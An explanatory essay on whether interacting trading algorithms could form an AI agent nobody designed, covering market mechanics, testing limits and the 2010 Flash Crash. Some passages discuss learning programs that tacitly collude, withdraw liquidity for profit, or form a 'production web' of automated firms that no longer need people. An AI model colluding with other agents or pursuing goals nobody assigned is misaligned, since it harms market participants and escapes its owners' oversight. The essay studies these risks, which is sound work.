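# Could automated trading produce AI agents that no one designed, and who would answer for them?

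## What does it mean for a trading system to become an agent no one designed?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when, where, how much or at what price to buy and sell. Banks, pension funds, hedge funds and specialised trading firms use it to trade shares, futures, currencies and, increasingly, bonds. Each firm writes, buys or trains its own programs, and thousands of these programs interact on electronic exchanges. Each program has an owner and each exchange has rules, but no one designed how the whole system behaves. A few writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that this system could one day act as an agent, with aims that none of the owners chose.

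An agent is a system whose behaviour is best explained by a goal, and which would act differently if other actions served that goal. A chess program is an agent because it looks for another way to win when its opponent blocks an attack. A boulder rolling downhill is not, since it will stop in the first ditch it meets even if the valley floor is much further down. Emergent agency is goal-directed behaviour that a collective shows but its individual members do not, and that nobody designed into it.

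### How an electronic market works

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain quantity of something. A limit order also sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it stays open if nobody will trade at that price. The exchange lists these open orders in a limit order book, ranked by price and then by time of arrival.

Suppose the order book for a share holds offers to sell 100 shares at $10.02, 300 at $10.05 and 500 at $10.10. A trader sends an order to buy 600 at whatever price is available. The order takes all of the first two batches and 200 shares of the third, at an average of about $10.06, so the lowest remaining offer is $10.10. The price rose eight cents because of the size of one order and the offers already in the book, without anyone deciding that it should.

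Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price far. Much of it comes from market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker that bids $10.00 and asks $10.02 makes two cents on each share it buys from one trader and sells to another. It loses money if the price drops while it still holds the shares, so it has good reason to widen the gap or withdraw its offers when prices swing sharply. Liquidity can therefore disappear when other traders most need it, because it depends partly on what market makers expect everyone else to do.

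EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly. Under MiFID II, the EU's main statute on securities markets, trading is algorithmic if a program sets even one parameter of an order, as the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The parameters include whether to send the order, its timing, price and quantity, and what to do with it afterwards. A trader who approves every order by hand is still trading algorithmically if a program chose the price. Software that only passes orders to an exchange, or alerts a person to an opportunity, falls outside the definition. ESMA notes that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception.

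High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds or less and holds positions briefly. The legal test, set out by Britain's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in its glossary entry *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, requires equipment that minimises delays (often by sitting next to the exchange's machines), no human intervention in individual orders, and a high rate of messages during the day. ESMA examined 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013 and found that high-frequency trading made up between 24% and 43% of the value traded, depending on how it was counted, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's summary of the results.

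Many trading programs follow rules that a programmer wrote line by line: if the ten-day average price rises above the fifty-day average, buy. A learning trader gets its rules from training on data or experience instead. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. In Q-learning, a simple form of this, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the estimate:

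Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the program's current estimate of the most reward it can get from the new situation, α sets how far one result shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The program also occasionally tries actions with low estimates, since otherwise it would never correct an estimate that was too low. The firm chooses the reward, perhaps profit minus a penalty for risk, and the program finds the behaviour that earns it.

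Agents built on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, are newer still. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) defines AI agents as language models with access to outside tools that let them, for example, run code, use the internet or perform trades. The industry calls any such system an agent, whether or not a goal best explains what it does. These systems made up 17% of the uses of AI that ESMA counted, mostly for firms' internal work, and only 5% of all uses ran with high autonomy, meaning no human in the loop. Financial firms are therefore using language-model agents, but the evidence does not yet show these agents trading freely with one another on any scale.

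### Outcomes, strategies and goals

People who worry about automated markets make at least three different claims, and tend to use the word "emergent" for all of them.

The weakest claim is that automated markets produce outcomes no participant intended. Few people would deny this. For example, a thousand programs might each be set to sell if the price falls by a certain amount, ranging from 2% to 10%. One large sale pushes the price down by 2%. The programs with the 2% threshold sell, which pushes the price down further and triggers the next group. Every program does exactly what its author wrote, and the result is a crash that nearly all their authors would have wanted to avoid. A more complicated feedback loop occurred in American shares during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010.

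A bolder claim is that automated markets produce strategies no one wrote. ESMA defines an algorithmic trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective". A trading system that learns can meet that definition even if nobody wrote its logic, because the firm defines the objective and training produces the method for pursuing it. This can also happen gradually. ESMA warns firms that a series of small recalibrations may add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested.

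Competition also pushes learning programs toward strategies that no one wrote. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how programs that exploit each other's weaknesses force each other to acquire new skills, and cites a simulated game of hide and seek in which the players developed sophisticated tool use and coordination. In a market, such a strategy might be tacit collusion, where prices or trades favour the sellers or traders jointly without any agreement or message between them. The strategy may be a pattern across several programs, each of which does well only as long as the others keep to it.

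The strongest claim is that a collection of programs comes to pursue a goal no one gave it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish what a collective can do from what it aims at, using termites as an example. Building a mound takes a colony, so the capability belongs to the colony. The goal of building a mound also predicts the colony's behaviour fairly well, though it would be odd to ascribe that goal to a single termite. This reasoning follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that one should ascribe a goal to a system only where doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Hammond and colleagues also imagine a group of moderation programs on a social network, each built only to raise engagement or filter out unwelcome posts, that together steadily shift users' political views.

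Suppose the trading programs of fifty firms, each rewarded only for its own profit, together kept a share's price swinging within a range that was profitable for them. That would be an unintended outcome, and possibly a strategy no one wrote. It would start to look like a collective goal if the swings returned by a new route whenever something suppressed them. For example, if the exchange slowed down order entry, the swings might reappear through trading in a related futures contract. But fifty programs separately seeking profit could also bring the swings back without any common goal. Telling these two explanations apart requires a proper test of agency, since an impression of purpose isn't enough.

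A crash is very weak evidence that a trading system has become an agent. A collection of programs with a goal of its own would presumably cause outcomes that no participant intended, so finding that markets produce such outcomes makes an emergent agent slightly more likely. By Bayes' rule, if a hypothesis H implies an observation E, observing E raises the probability of H from P(H) to P(H)/P(E). Someone who was already 95% sure that markets produce unintended outcomes, and who gave an emergent agent a 1% chance, should move to about 1.05%. Once that person is certain that markets produce unintended outcomes, another crash of the same sort should not change their estimate.

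Better evidence would be something that a collective goal predicts and ordinary feedback does not. Crashes are poor candidates. The thousand selling programs fully explain their crash, and adding a goal predicts nothing more. The crash also fails the boulder test, because nothing in the programs' rules makes them look for another way to bring the price down if a trading halt breaks the chain of sales. It is also hard to see what goal the crash would serve, since it costs most of the participants money.

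None of this is evidence against emergent agency. If a market did develop a collective goal, it might well show up as a pattern that kept restoring itself after disturbances, and a researcher who studied only crashes could miss it.

Evidence of unwritten strategies gets closer, I think most readers would agree, but it still leaves a gap.

Programs can arrive at flexible, goal-serving behaviour that their owners did not foresee. But the firm still sets the goal, and the behaviour usually belongs to a single program. When individual programs develop tool use or communication under pressure from other programs, Hammond and colleagues treat it as an effect of selection. They reserve the term "emergent agency" for the collective. Showing that many programs, each with its own goal, have become one collective with a goal of its own requires separate evidence.

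### The history of the idea

An early version of the strongest claim appears in *The Awakening Marketplace*, an undated essay by Tim Tyler that cites an investor's earnings for 2007 and so cannot be much older than 2008. Tyler asked which practical problem was most likely to drive the creation of the first machine intelligence. His candidates included a "super librarian" that grows out of a search company and a government security system, but he wanted to draw attention to the "super trader scenario", in which the stock market wakes up. He described the market as a network of human and machine agents trying to work out where the world's money should go. The machine portion would grow until a very capable AI spread across many countries was solving most of the problem.

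Tyler's reasons were largely economic. Trading is profitable, so development would not run short of money. It also rewards a broad understanding of the world, competition is constant, and the work divides easily among machines in different places. Money gives machines something definite to maximise, since traders already behave roughly as though wealth were a measure of utility. Tyler also saw a danger in this, because money is an inaccurate proxy for what people want, and a superintelligence bent on creating wealth might seize the World Bank and print dollars. He still thought the scenario more promising than a governmental or military AI, partly because a distributed technology seemed less likely to benefit only a tiny minority.

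The argument is weakest where it moves from individual traders to the whole network. Tyler describes each trader's problem as how best to allocate that trader's own section of the world's resources, and then describes the network as trying to allocate all of them. But a thousand traders can each allocate their own section without anyone or anything trying to allocate the whole. The essay also switches between a market that becomes intelligent and a single superintelligence that trades to get rich, and only the market would be an agent that no one designed.

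About fifteen years later, the idea returned with an emphasis on accountability. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) first ask whether any unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If none is, they call this "diffusion of responsibility", and their real-world example is the Flash Crash, in which trading algorithms from various companies interacted. They add a fictional "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people. Each company has objectives, learned by imitating human business leaders, but the web as a whole does not need a goal to cause harm. It is enough that the companies have no commercial reason to protect human well-being and that people cannot agree on when to stop them.

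In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues listed emergent agency as one of seven risk factors. They classed the Flash Crash under a separate factor, "destabilising dynamics", which fits the distinction between an unintended outcome and a goal no one assigned. They called discussion of emergent agency "necessarily quite speculative". They cited simple robots modelled on termites that had built structures without central coordination, but knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and of none in any system that posed an obvious risk.

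*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, again draws a comparison with finance. It considers whether general AI could arise from many narrower agents working together, and describes two ways this might happen. The agents could form a group agent, as people do when they form a corporation, and the group might then have motives distinct from those of its members. Or they could interact as people do in financial markets, each following its own incentives and information, while price signals combine their decisions into capacities that no participant has alone.

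Tomašev and colleagues use the market to illustrate collective capacity and the corporation to illustrate collective motive. This distinction matters for trading systems. A corporation has directors, a budget and people whose job is to decide its purpose, whereas market prices can combine a great deal of scattered knowledge without the market having a goal.

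## Who designs the parts of a trading system, and who designs the whole?

An order to sell shares passes through software that several organisations wrote for different reasons. Following one order from start to finish shows what each organisation controls.

### The path of one order

Suppose the manager of a pension fund decides to sell 200,000 shares of a company by the end of the day. She knows what the fund holds and why it is selling, and she can look up the current price, but she does not know whether ten other funds made the same decision this morning.

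Offering all the shares at once would push the price down, so she uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones and spreads them over time. Brokers' developers write many of these programs. The client picks one and sets its objective, for example to sell steadily without exceeding a tenth of the market's total volume. Execution algorithms have become more common in currency markets as trading has become more automated and more dispersed across venues, according to *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. A broker can test such a program by replaying records of past trading. But in a replay the other traders do what they did on the day, whatever the program does, so the test can't show how they would respond to it.

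Each small order then goes through the broker's risk checks, which block orders that are too large, too far from the current price or beyond the client's credit limit. The broker writes or buys these checks to protect itself and to meet its legal duties, and its staff can test them with deliberately faulty orders. Good checks catch mistakes like the one in 2012, when software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out a flood of unintended orders. But each broker's checks cover only its own orders, so a thousand sensible orders from a hundred brokers will pass every check even if together they are more than the market can absorb.

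Next, an order router picks where to send the order. Staff at the SEC, the American securities regulator, give three examples of destinations: an exchange, an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders without being an exchange) and a market maker that trades away from the exchanges. The broker or a software supplier writes the router, and the broker decides how much weight it gives to price, fees, speed and the chance of completing the trade. The router works from the prices that venues publish, which are slightly out of date when they arrive, and some private venues publish nothing about their waiting orders.

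If the order goes to an exchange, a program called the matching engine pairs it with an order on the other side. Engineers at the exchange write and test the engine, and managers choose the rules, usually under a regulator's supervision. The exchange receives only the orders sent to it, not those waiting elsewhere. The engine matches 2,000 small sales the same way whether they come from one pension fund or from 2,000 savers.

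The exchange then publishes the trade and the updated order book on its data feed, without the traders' names. Programs at other firms react within a fraction of a millisecond. One market maker's program detects the steady selling and lowers its bid. Another firm's program calculates that a related futures contract now looks expensive by comparison, and sells it. The pension fund's execution algorithm uses the new prices and volumes from the same feed to adjust its next order, so it is partly reacting to the effects of its own selling. Half a dozen organisations built the parts of this loop. Each firm wrote and tested its program without access to the others, and none of the organisations has tested the loop from end to end.

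Someone chose an objective for every program in the loop, but that objective was rarely a stable market. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-machine social systems* that firms typically design market algorithms to benefit the owner, without regard for market stability. The market may benefit anyway, for example when programs that look for mispriced shares bring their prices back into line.

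### Five kinds of designer

The "designer" of a program could be the person who writes its code, sets its objective, chooses its training data, sets the rules of the market it trades in, or decides to deploy it. These are often different people, some of whom work for different organisations. The table compares a single learning trader, which a firm uses for market making, with the whole market.

| Who... | For one learning trader | For the whole market |
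|---|---|---|
| writes the code? | The firm's engineers, often with outside software libraries | Thousands of teams, each writing its own part |
| sets the objective? | The head of the trading desk, for example profit minus a penalty for risk | No one |
| chooses the training data? | The firm's researchers, for example two years of order-book records | No one |
| sets the market's rules? | The exchange and its regulator | Many exchanges and regulators, each for its own part |
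| decides to deploy? | A manager at the firm | No one; firms connect and disconnect separately |

The distinction between kinds of designer matters when something goes wrong. If a program offers shares at a hundredth of their value because of a typing error, the engineer who wrote that line can fix it. But if the program learns to withdraw its offers whenever other traders most need them, because that earns the most profit, the code may contain no errors. The person to question is then whoever set the objective, or whoever saw this behaviour in tests and deployed the program anyway.

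For each part, someone fills every design role that applies, though not every part has all five kinds of designer. A matching engine, for example, follows fixed rules, so no one chooses training data for it.

The training data connect the parts in a way that no one planned. A firm's researchers choose which records to use, but those records show what everyone else's traders and programs did. If a competitor's program starts trading more cautiously, next year's records will include those trades, and programs trained on them may learn to exploit or copy the new behavior. Each firm therefore has some influence on its competitors' programs.

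### Systems made of independent systems

Engineers have studied other large systems that lack a single owner. *The Global Financial Markets*, a review by Cliff and Northrop that the British government's Foresight project commissioned, describes the world's markets as a "system of systems". Its definition comes from Maier, an engineer who proposed two tests in 1998. The components must be operationally independent, meaning that each could still do something useful if the system were split up. They must also be managerially independent, meaning that their owners actually acquire and run them separately.

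On a strict reading, the space shuttle at launch fails both tests. Engineers designed the orbiter, fuel tank and boosters to work together, and NASA commanded all of them. Markets pass both tests. If one exchange closes, a broker's router can still send orders elsewhere, and the broker can replace the router without the exchange's permission.

Maier also sorted systems of systems by who runs them and for what purpose. A directed system is built and managed for a specific purpose. A collaborative system has a central organisation that cannot force its members to work towards the agreed purpose, so they do so voluntarily. A virtual system has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. Cliff and Northrop place the financial markets in this last category, although they think the label hides how much the members both compete and cooperate.

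This classification bears on whether a market could become an agent. A directed system gets its purpose from whoever runs it, whereas a virtual system would have to acquire a goal in some other way. The lack of an assigned purpose leaves room for emergent agency but doesn't make it likely. A traffic jam, for example, has no assigned purpose and no goals.

In *Large-scale Complex IT Systems*, Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2011) prefer to call such an arrangement a "coalition of systems". Its members cooperate out of self-interest, may be hostile to each other, and join or leave as their interests change. No one designs anything for the coalition as a whole except its protocols, the agreed procedures by which members communicate.

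Sommerville and colleagues argue that ordinary software engineering relies on three assumptions, all of which fail for coalitions. The first is that a system's owner controls how it develops, but a market has no such owner, and a trading firm can rewrite its program overnight without telling anyone. The second is that people make decisions rationally and on technical grounds, but they also want to protect their positions and avoid losing face. The third is that the problem is definable and has clear boundaries, but the boundaries of the American share market, for instance, are hard to define. It might include the futures contracts whose prices move with it, or the news services whose headlines some programs read.

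The Flash Crash is their main example. They argue that it happened because programs under separate management interacted to create conditions that none of their owners or developers had foreseen, not because of a software bug. If this is right, looking for a faulty component would have been a mistake, because each component could have passed its own tests.

A generation ago, people did most of their trading face to face or by telephone, according to *A Material Sociology of High-Frequency Trading*, the University of Edinburgh's page on a research project by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. His book *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021) is about the change to ultrafast trading, increasingly between algorithms. Cliff and Northrop describe the growth of such systems as "unplanned accretion", in which people keep joining new systems to the ones already there. They add that even a system built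 to a single plan would depart from it, because at this scale some component is always failing and its replacement may not be identical to the original.

The race for speed shows how this kind of growth can follow from a simple rule. Most electronic exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) say in *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* that this worked reasonably well for decades, until high-frequency trading turned speed into a major advantage. A fast trader could now react to news by trading against a market maker's old price before the market maker could withdraw it, which the industry calls sniping. To avoid these losses, market makers had to become faster too, and the traders' responses to one another produced a race that the exchanges had not designed.

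### Human action without human design

Social theorists described this kind of order long before computers existed. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson (1723–1816) called much of society "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". According to the Online Library of Liberty, the economist Friedrich Hayek took his idea of "spontaneous order" from Ferguson. In *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), Hayek criticised the ancient habit of dividing everything into the natural and the artificial. A language fits neither category well, since people made it but nobody planned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* quotes a passage in which he claims that social theory has a subject only because such unplanned order exists.

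Hayek's phrase "the results of human action but not of human design" describes an automated market well, but it isn't praise, since it also describes a bank run.

One could object that people do design markets, since exchanges write rulebooks, legislators pass statutes, and regulators decide what to permit. Hayek wanted institutions to grow without a plan, but he also thought that someone had to deliberately design a constitution. Many commentators have called this a contradiction, but Servant (2018) argues in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design* that the two ideas complement each other. On that view, an undesigned order can grow within designed rules, and the strength of the objection depends on how much those rules determine.

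Inverso and colleagues distinguish between properties that follow from a market's rules alone and properties that also depend on how traders behave. For example, once an exchange has processed the waiting orders, the highest bid must be lower than the lowest offer, since otherwise those two orders would have traded. An exchange can guarantee this whatever the traders do. It can't guarantee liquidity or stability in the same way, because these also depend on what traders do.

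Other regularities are not in any exchange's rulebook. Large price movements happen more often than one would expect, in many markets and periods. Researchers have also found a "square-root law" in trading data, according to which an order of total size Q moves the price on average by an amount roughly proportional to √Q. If the pension fund sold 800,000 shares instead of 200,000, the average effect on the price would be about twice as large, not four times. The effect also seems to depend only weakly on how the execution algorithm splits the order.

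The objection is therefore partly right. Rule-makers design the core of each market and have a good deal of influence over the rest. For instance, if an exchange collected orders for a short interval and processed them together, being a millisecond faster would matter much less. But rule-makers only influence how traders behave. They don't design the result, and it can still surprise them.

Cliff and Northrop give the example of London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed when groups of people walked across it. The bridge was stable on its own, but the bridge and its users together were not, and engineers took two years to fix the problem. The designers of an exchange are in a similar position, except that their users also compete with each other and trade on many other exchanges at the same time.

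No one has the authority to close and repair all of the connected markets. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges cancelled some of the share trades made at absurd prices. The crash had also spread to currency markets, which had no procedure for cancelling trades, so the trades there stood.

Oversight is just as fragmented. *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, an article in the trade publication The DESK, reported that no regulator could see most trading in US government bonds and the related futures, although CME, an American exchange group, could after it bought another company in 2018.

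### Why no one can test the whole

Suppose every firm gave its programs to one laboratory to test together before anyone used them. The laboratory would have to check every sequence in which the programs might act, because the sequence can change the result. Say a market maker has the lowest offer for a share, 100 shares at $10.02, and the next-lowest offer is 300 shares at $10.05. A trader tries to buy 100 shares just as the market maker tries to cancel its offer. The trader pays $10.02 if the purchase arrives first and $10.05 if the cancellation does.

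Inverso and colleagues estimate how fast the possibilities multiply. They start with three agents that each perform four actions in a fixed sequence. There are twelve places in the combined sequence. The first agent's actions can occupy any four of them, which gives 495 possibilities. The second agent's can occupy any four of the remaining eight, which gives 70, and the third agent's fill the rest. Multiplying 495 by 70 gives 34,650 sequences. In general, n agents with k actions each can interleave in

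(nk)! / (k!)ⁿ

ways, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Adding one agent, and one action for each agent, gives 20!/(5!)⁴, or about 11.7 billion. Doing the same again, with five agents and six actions each, gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸.

A computer that checked a million sequences per second would finish the smallest case in about 0.035 seconds and the second in a little over three hours. The third, with only five traders performing six actions each, would take about 43,000 years.

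These numbers overstate the problem in one way, because many sequences lead to the same result and a well-designed test can skip the duplicates. For example, when two traders buy shares in unrelated companies, it doesn't matter who buys first. But the calculation assumes that each agent's actions are fixed in advance. If an agent can choose between buying and selling, that can double the number of states to check. Messages can also arrive out of order, and new traders can join at any time, so there is no maximum number of agents. A test of stability also has no natural stopping point, because a market that has been stable for a thousand steps could still crash on the next one.

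Exhaustive testing works in some industries. Cliff and Northrop note that chipmakers exhaustively simulate a new design's responses before manufacturing it, when mistakes are still cheap to fix. But a chipmaker knows the whole design, and it doesn't change during the test.

Symbolic analysis improves on checking one sequence at a time by reasoning about whole sets of behaviours at once, much as algebra can prove something about every number without trying each one. Inverso and colleagues expect it to solve part of the problem, and suggest combining exhaustive analysis of a small system with simulation of a larger one. But they report that formally verifying simplified ant colonies can become unfeasible after only a few rounds of action. Methods adapted to the problem have extended simulations of flocking birds to a few hundred rounds. A trading day contains far more events than that, and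 traders have more complicated strategies than birds in a model.

Cliff and Northrop propose large simulations of the financial system, comparable to national weather models, that would estimate how likely different outcomes are and reveal some failures, though not all, before they happen. They suggest building several models independently so that one model's errors would not mislead everyone. A weather forecast does not change the weather, but traders may change their behaviour when they learn a simulation's results. This could help if it calmed the market, but it could also make the forecast wrong.

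Greater computing power and full access to everyone's code would solve only part of the problem. Sommerville and colleagues distinguish "epistemic complexity", which comes from knowing too little about a system, from "inherent complexity", which comes from relationships between its parts that change as it runs. The imaginary laboratory would reduce the epistemic kind. But Cliff and Northrop describe how, during the Flash Crash, some exchanges invoked a rule that let them stop treating other exchanges' price data as valid. This changed the connections between markets during the crash, so a test of the system from that morning could have missed how it worked by the afternoon.

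## What have market crashes shown about outcomes no participant intended?

No laboratory can test the connected markets in advance, but investigators can study a failure afterwards because exchanges record every trade. The failure they have studied most closely is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. American share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published a joint report on the crash that September.

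### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The fall began in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that trades only at CME. Its value follows an index of 500 large American companies. Someone who owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, since the seller makes money if the index falls. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and there were fewer waiting orders than usual. At 2.32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm instructed only to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

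At first there were enough buyers. They were investors who wanted the contracts, high-frequency traders, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between linked markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, or funds that track the index, which spread the selling to the share market.

High-frequency traders rarely hold contracts for long, so they soon began to sell what they had bought. The E-mini lost about 3% in the four minutes from 2.41. Then, in fourteen seconds just after 2.45, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. They were mostly passing the same contracts to each other, which the joint report called "hot-potato" volume. By 28 seconds after 2.45, the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning.

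At that moment an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading for five seconds. It guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell (or buy) once the price reaches a certain level. If the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points, the safeguard pauses trading. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarts with an auction like the one that opens the day. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

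Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after extreme price movements so that staff could check the data, and market makers had widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or left the market. An order to sell at any price therefore went to whatever bid remained, sometimes a one-cent placeholder that nobody had expected to trade on. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 level. Many of these orders came from ordinary savers. By 3.08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had been before the drop.

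Every group had a narrow, fairly sensible aim. The fund company wanted insurance, the high-frequency traders wanted to avoid holding a large position, the arbitrageurs wanted to profit from a price gap, and the firms that paused wanted to avoid trading on bad data. None would have gained from selling a sound company's shares for a cent.

### The feedback between volume and selling

The 9% rule was meant to make the program cautious. The program sells faster when trading is busy, because the market should then absorb a large sale more easily, and slows down when trading is quiet. This works as long as volume is a good sign of how many people want to buy.

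If 1,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 90 in the next. If high-frequency traders then start passing contracts among themselves and volume rises to 10,000, the program sells 900, although no new buyer wants to keep them.

The program's own sales can produce that increase. Say that other people's business accounts for B contracts of volume each minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands k times, all within the minute, before it reaches someone who keeps it. If the program sold s contracts in one minute, the volume in that minute was B + ks, and its sales in the next are

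s′ = 0.09 (B + ks)

Suppose other trading, B, is 1,000 contracts a minute. If every buyer keeps what they buy, each contract changes hands once (k = 1) and the program's sales settle at about 99 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands ten times, the program sells 90 in the first minute, 171 in the second and 244 in the third, and its sales approach 900 a minute. Total volume is then close to 10,000, and 9,000 of that is the program's own contracts changing hands. If each contract changes hands more than about eleven times (1 ÷ 0.09), the program's sales keep growing until it finishes or nobody will trade.

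This is a simplified model, and k was certainly not constant on the day, but the real quantities were large enough for the problem to matter. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen and a half minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. At that pace, it alone would have used up the last 1,050 contracts' worth of bids in about 24 seconds if nobody had added new ones.

Price swings also reduce liquidity. Market makers offer to buy less, so each further sale moves the price more. In their study of the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues describe a model by the economists Huang and Wang in which a lack of liquidity makes prices fall without any bad news. Being ready to trade all day costs money, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a rare large sell order. When one arrives, the price has to drop far enough to compensate them for the extra risk.

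CME Group (2010) disputed the emphasis on the fund company's sale, pointing out that it was genuine hedging for a $75 billion portfolio. The sale made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while it was running. The 9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program's settings held it to about that share. It would have been close to 9% whether the rest of the volume came from buyers who held on to their contracts or from traders passing the same contracts around.

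Accounts also differed on how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, never selling to bids already in the order book. The researchers Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the program's orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

The strongest evidence against the program's settings comes from an earlier sale of similar size by the same fund company. According to the joint report, the company used a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* notes that firms of this kind may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble, which is a reason not to blame the sale alone. But sales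 this large were rare, and this one was made in a nervous market by a program that ignored the price.

### What the fastest traders did

After the crash of 6 May 2010, many commentators suspected high-frequency traders and assumed that they had panicked or withdrawn from the market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using CME's confidential records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it.

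Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much as intermediaries. They called the sixteen most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, nearly 200 on an average day, "Market Makers". None of them had a formal duty to keep trading, because the E-mini market imposes none.

The intermediaries could not have absorbed the sale. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Opportunistic traders, a looser group that probably included many arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time, bought most of the difference.

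Kirilenko and colleagues then estimated how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second. On the three ordinary days, the market makers tended to buy as the price fell, as a textbook market maker does. High-frequency traders tended to buy as it rose and sell as it fell. They were also unusually good at taking the last contracts available at a price just before it changed. They normally accounted for about 34% of the selling that traded against the best bid, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before that bid dropped.

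As the price fell on 6 May, the market makers' trading pattern changed significantly, but the high-frequency traders' did not. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further as they sold. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues judged that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by insisting on trading at once, before slower traders could.

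The result is limited because the records contain only completed trades. They can't show whether high-frequency traders cancelled their waiting offers, which is one of the main ways liquidity disappears. The data also cover only thirteen minutes, so a change could have gone undetected.

If the finding is right, the high-frequency programs' effect on the market could change even though the programs did not. Selling 2,000 contracts quickly would hardly matter in a full order book, but it matters a great deal when there are about 1,000 bids left. Someone who studied only the programs would have found them behaving on Thursday much as they had on Wednesday.

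### Navinder Sarao

For almost five years, the official account included no manipulator. Then, on 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader who worked from his home in London. American prosecutors and the CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about the market by placing orders one intends to cancel.

According to the CFTC, Sarao had modified an ordinary trading platform to place four to six very large sell orders at once, each one price step from the next. As the price moved, the program moved the orders with it, keeping them at least three or four steps from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. Large visible sell orders tend to push the price down, and Sarao allegedly traded to profit from the movement. On 6 May 2010 he ran the program continuously for over two hours before the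 crash, applying close to $200 million of selling pressure. The CFTC alleged that this made the order book extremely lopsided and so "contributed to market conditions that led to the Flash Crash".

The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in the criminal case and would settle its civil case. The settlement required him to pay more than $38 million and banned him from trading for life. It covered successful manipulation on at least twelve days, including 6 May 2010, according to *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*.

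He originally faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. In January 2020 a Chicago judge gave him a year of home detention and no prison time beyond the four months he had spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

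This did not settle how much Sarao had contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title, examined the day's trading in much finer detail than the official report. According to Fortune (2016), they thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it. They broadly supported the 2010 explanation that a large sale was carried out disruptively in a fragile market.

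Aldrich and colleagues deny that Sarao caused the Flash Crash, while the CFTC alleged that he contributed to the conditions for it, and they could both be right. The CFTC also said that he used the program on more than 400 trading days, only one of which was the day of the crash, so his orders were not enough to cause a crash by themselves. They might still have made a crash more likely on a day when the market was already short of buyers.

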